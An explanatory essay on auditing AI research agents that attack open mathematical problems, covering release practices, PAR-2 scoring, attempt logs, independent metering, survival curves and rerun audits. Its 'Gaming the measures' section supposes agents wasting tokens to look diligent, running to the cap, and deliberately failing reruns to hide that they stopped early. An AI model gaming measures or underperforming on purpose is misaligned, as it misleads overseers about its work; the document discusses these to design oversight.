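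Readers can count the failures when someone other than the developer picks the problems. In the First Proof challenge, experts supplied ten research problems, and OpenAI published its attempts at all of them. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, and that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

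On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* said that a newer model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had by then approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

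The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the October release, asks for several kinds of information that would help an overseer:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | "Internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | Prompts for ten results |
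| Summarise the model's reasoning | Summaries for ten results |
| Give the time taken and estimated cost | Estimates of computing used, averaging three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Provide computer-checked proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems tried in total |
| Stop testing closed models on advanced problems | Declined |

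The count of prompts comes from Leech and colleagues; OpenAI mentioned only the ten summaries in its announcement. AGMAI also asks companies to explain how they chose the problems, which would help readers interpret the success rate. OpenAI responded to the last recommendation by saying that testing its internal models helps it develop tools for scientists.

The October release was much more informative than the August one because it included the number of problems. But even if a release fully complied with the recommendations, an overseer couldn't calculate the cost per result with failures included, or judge when the model should have stopped. The recommendations cover the cost of each result and the number of failures, but not the cost of each failure.

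### How solver competitions count failures

Competitions between solvers avoid most of these problems. In the SAT Competition, the organisers choose the formulas, run every solver on the same kind of computer with the same time limit, and publish the result on every formula, so an entrant can't leave out a failure or give its solver more time.

The main score in recent years has been PAR-2, short for penalised average running time with a factor of 2. Each unsolved formula counts as twice the time limit. If a solver attempts N formulas with a limit L and leaves u of them unsolved, then

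PAR-2 = (total time on solved formulas + 2·L·u) / N.

Lower scores are better. Suppose the limit is 5,000 seconds and a solver finishes three of five formulas, in 100, 900 and 2,000 seconds. Its score is (3,000 + 20,000)/5, or 4,600 seconds. Its average over the solved formulas alone would be 1,000 seconds, and it could improve if the solver failed on the slowest one.

The same formula works with money. In the benchmark run of FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of 68 conjectures within the $300 cap, for $465 in total. Its PAR-2 score is

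($465 + 66 × $600) / 68 = $589.

The two successes cost $233 on average, which looks far better. A model that resolved nothing would score $600. The success rate and the three-hour average aren't enough to calculate this score for OpenAI's 4,000 problems, because the score also requires a cap.

CASC, the competition for theorem provers, ranks entrants by how many problems they solve and uses the average time on solved problems only to break ties, so a prover can't win by solving a few easy problems quickly.

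PAR-2 penalizes a solver that gives up after one second as much as one that works until the limit, so giving up early never improves the score, even though the abandonment rule often requires it. For agents that spend real money, an overseer should therefore report the amount spent next to the score. The factor of 2 is also arbitrary, since it doesn't reflect what a solution is worth.

### A complete attempt log

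An audit of a research agent can use the same practices. Before the work begins, the owner should write down the problems, the cap on each attempt and the number of attempts allowed. The agent may later have good reasons to exceed a cap or add a problem, but it should record each change and the reason for it. Otherwise it could raise the cap only on problems that turn out to be solvable, and the published results would make the original cap look better than it was.

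The attempt log then records what happened, as in this invented example:

| Attempt | Problem | Cap | Spent | Outcome | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | $300 | $84 | Proof accepted | Success |
| 102 | B | $300 | $300 | No proof | Reached the cap |
| 103 | C | $300 | $60 | No proof | Agent gave up |
| 104 | D | $300 | $12 | No proof | Server failure |

Without the last column, the three failures would look alike. Reaching the cap and giving up need different responses, as they do with theorem provers. After a server failure, the owner can just repeat the attempt. The log should also record the model version and the exact statement the model worked on, because a later correction to the statement could make an old failure irrelevant.

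Each entry should be created before its attempt starts, and entries should be numbered in sequence so that deleting one leaves a gap. Medical researchers similarly register clinical trials in advance so that they can't leave disappointing ones unpublished without anyone noticing.

Infrastructure failures belong in the log even if the analysis leaves them out. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded attempts that such failures ended before a verdict. That is reasonable when estimating how often a model succeeds, but the owner still pays for those attempts. A developer could also label an embarrassing run an infrastructure failure, so an overseer should check whether these failures are unusually common on hard problems.

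### Metering outside the agent

The agent shouldn't be the only source for the figures in the "spent" column. A separate program can count the tokens the agent uses, and the overseer can compare the log's total with the model provider's bill. If the log adds up to $180,000 and the bill is $220,000, the $40,000 difference comes from attempts that are missing from the log or recorded at the wrong price.

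FrontierMath Erdős shows how a wrong price can go unnoticed during a run. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending using the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The actual prices were about twice as high. The 65 attempts that the program stopped at its $300 limit had each spent between $545 and $572, a total overspend of about $16,000 to $18,000.

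The researchers could correct the results because they had kept the token counts. They recalculated every cost at the real prices, which took the $405 disproof of problem 1 out of the score. An overseer should store token counts as well as dollar costs, since prices can change or turn out to be wrong.

The correction couldn't undo the effect on the model's behaviour. GPT-6 Astra could check its remaining budget during the run, and when it had really spent $300, the display showed about $160. It might have worked differently if the display had shown that its money had run out. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this but decided that discarding the whole run would have been worse.

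The meter in this case was already outside the agent, but that independence wasn't enough to make it accurate. Comparing the meter with a bill after the first few attempts would probably have exposed the error for a small part of the cost.

### Survival curves that include unfinished attempts

With a complete log, an overseer can estimate how the chance of success grows with spending. Censored attempts make this harder, because some stopped at $60 and others at $300. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. At each cost where an attempt succeeded, it divides the number of successes, d, by the number of attempts that were still running, n. The share still unsolved after spending t is then

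S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · …,

with one factor for each cost up to t at which a success occurred.

Suppose an agent attempts ten different problems, with a $300 cap on each. It succeeds on three, at $40, $100 and $250. It gives up on three others at $60 each and reaches the cap on the last four.

| Spending | Attempts still running | What happens | Share unsolved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
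| $40 | 10 | 1 succeeds | 90% |
| $60 | 9 | Agent gives up on 3 | 90% |
| $100 | 6 | 1 succeeds | 75% |
| $250 | 5 | 1 succeeds | 60% |

An estimated 40% of problems would be solved within $300 if the agent never gave up, but only 30% of the attempts succeeded.

This estimate assumes that the three abandoned attempts were as likely to succeed as the others that had reached $60. The true figure might be 30% if the agent had good judgement and gave up on the least promising attempts, or 60% if it had poor judgement and all three would have succeeded. The overseer can't tell from the log which is the case, and has to try some of the problems again to find out.

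### How many reruns are enough

A rerun audit takes a random sample of abandoned problems and gives each a new attempt with the full cap. If a share q of the abandoned problems are still within the agent's reach, and p is again the chance that a full attempt resolves one of those, each rerun succeeds with probability q·p. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the overseer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q·p)

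reruns, rounded up. With a cap of $300, this gives:

| Abandoned problems still within reach | Reruns if p = 1 | Reruns if p = 1/3 | Maximum cost if p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 44 | $13,200 |
| 10% | 29 | 89 | $26,700 |
| 5% | 59 | 179 | $53,700 |
| 1% | 299 | 898 | $269,400 |

Detecting rare faults takes many more reruns than detecting severe ones. The number needed hardly depends on how many problems the agent abandoned. In OpenAI's October release, 89 reruns would cover about 2.5% of the roughly 3,600 problems without a result.

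A single successful rerun shows that the agent abandoned at least one solvable problem, but this may not have been a mistake. If a resolution is worth $10,000 and an attempt costs $300, another attempt is worth paying for only when its chance of success is above 3%. A better test is to compare the reruns' success rate with this 3% threshold. If the true rate were 3%, 100 reruns would produce seven or more successes only about 3% of the time, so seven successes would be good evidence that the agent gives up too early. If the true rate were 10%, 100 reruns would produce at least seven successes 88% of the time.

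GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts on FrontierMath Erdős worked like an informal rerun audit. But they provide little evidence about the $300 cap, because the attempts often had larger budgets and the problems were not a random sample.

The sample should come from the closed log, and the agent shouldn't know in advance which problems will be in it. CASC has a similar safeguard. It draws its problems at random, using a starting number supplied by the competition's panel. The reruns also need to use the same model as the original attempts, because a newer model would solve some abandoned problems even if the old one had been right to stop.

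### The price of an audit

Reruns spend money on problems the agent has already failed to solve, but they can also produce valuable results. In the example where each resolution is worth $10,000, 100 reruns cost at most $30,000. If 10% succeed, they produce results worth $100,000. If none succeed, the owner has lost up to $30,000 but has learned that the agent probably wasn't abandoning many solvable problems. Reruns on this scale make sense for a laboratory with thousands of attempts. Someone with 20 problems would do better to read the logs and repeat one or two attempts that stopped unusually early.

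Reruns are harder to arrange when the model is secret, as it was in October, because outsiders can't run it. OpenAI could still have let an independent group choose the sample and monitor compute use while the company ran the attempts.

### Secrecy

A company may not want competitors to know which problems it is working on or how much it spends. It can publish totals without listing the failures, as OpenAI did with its figure of about 4,000. It could also publish a survival curve that doesn't name any problems.

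Totals are only as reliable as the log behind them, but a company can make later edits to the log detectable while keeping it private. Each day, it publishes a hash of the log, a short code that would change if anyone edited an entry. An auditor who later inspects the log in private can recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches the published one. The company could still fail to log an attempt, so the comparison with the computing bill remains necessary.

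### Gaming the measures

When an overseer rewards a measure, agents and their developers have a reason to raise their score on it instead of improving the work. Adding easy problems can inflate a success rate. If OpenAI had added 1,000 easy problems and solved 900 of them, its rate would have risen from 9% to 25%. An agent that has to use its whole budget can waste tokens to look diligent, and one that loses credit for giving up can keep running until it reaches the cap.

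Fixing the list of problems in advance deals with the first trick, provided that someone independent checks how hard the problems are. Random reruns are a better defence against wasted effort because they depend on whether a verifier accepts a proof, not on how busy the agent looked. However, an agent could hide that it stopped early by failing the reruns on purpose. Making reruns look like ordinary attempts and giving some of the problems to a different model of similar ability would both make this harder.

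On research questions without a verifier, human judges have to assess the reruns, and they are slower and less consistent than a verifier. An overseer could still use the log to see immediately, for example, how early the TabPFN agent rejected all its approaches and how much money it left unspent.

### Low effort or bad luck

Even with a perfect log, an overseer often can't tell why a particular attempt failed. Suppose an agent stops after spending $60 of its $300 budget on a problem, and the overseer then makes ten full attempts, four of which succeed. A full attempt therefore has about a 40% chance of success, so the agent would still have failed about 60% of the time if it had spent the whole $300. The overseer can conclude from the reruns that the problem was worth another try, but not that the agent would have solved it by working longer.

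The overseer can measure the effect of early stopping by randomly assigning problems to two groups. In one group the agent may stop when it likes, and in the other it has to continue until it succeeds or reaches the cap. Random assignment means that luck affects both groups equally on average. The groups have to be large because success is rare on open problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 10%, the overseer needs about 430 problems in each group. OpenAI's list of 4,000 would be long enough, but the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős would be too few.
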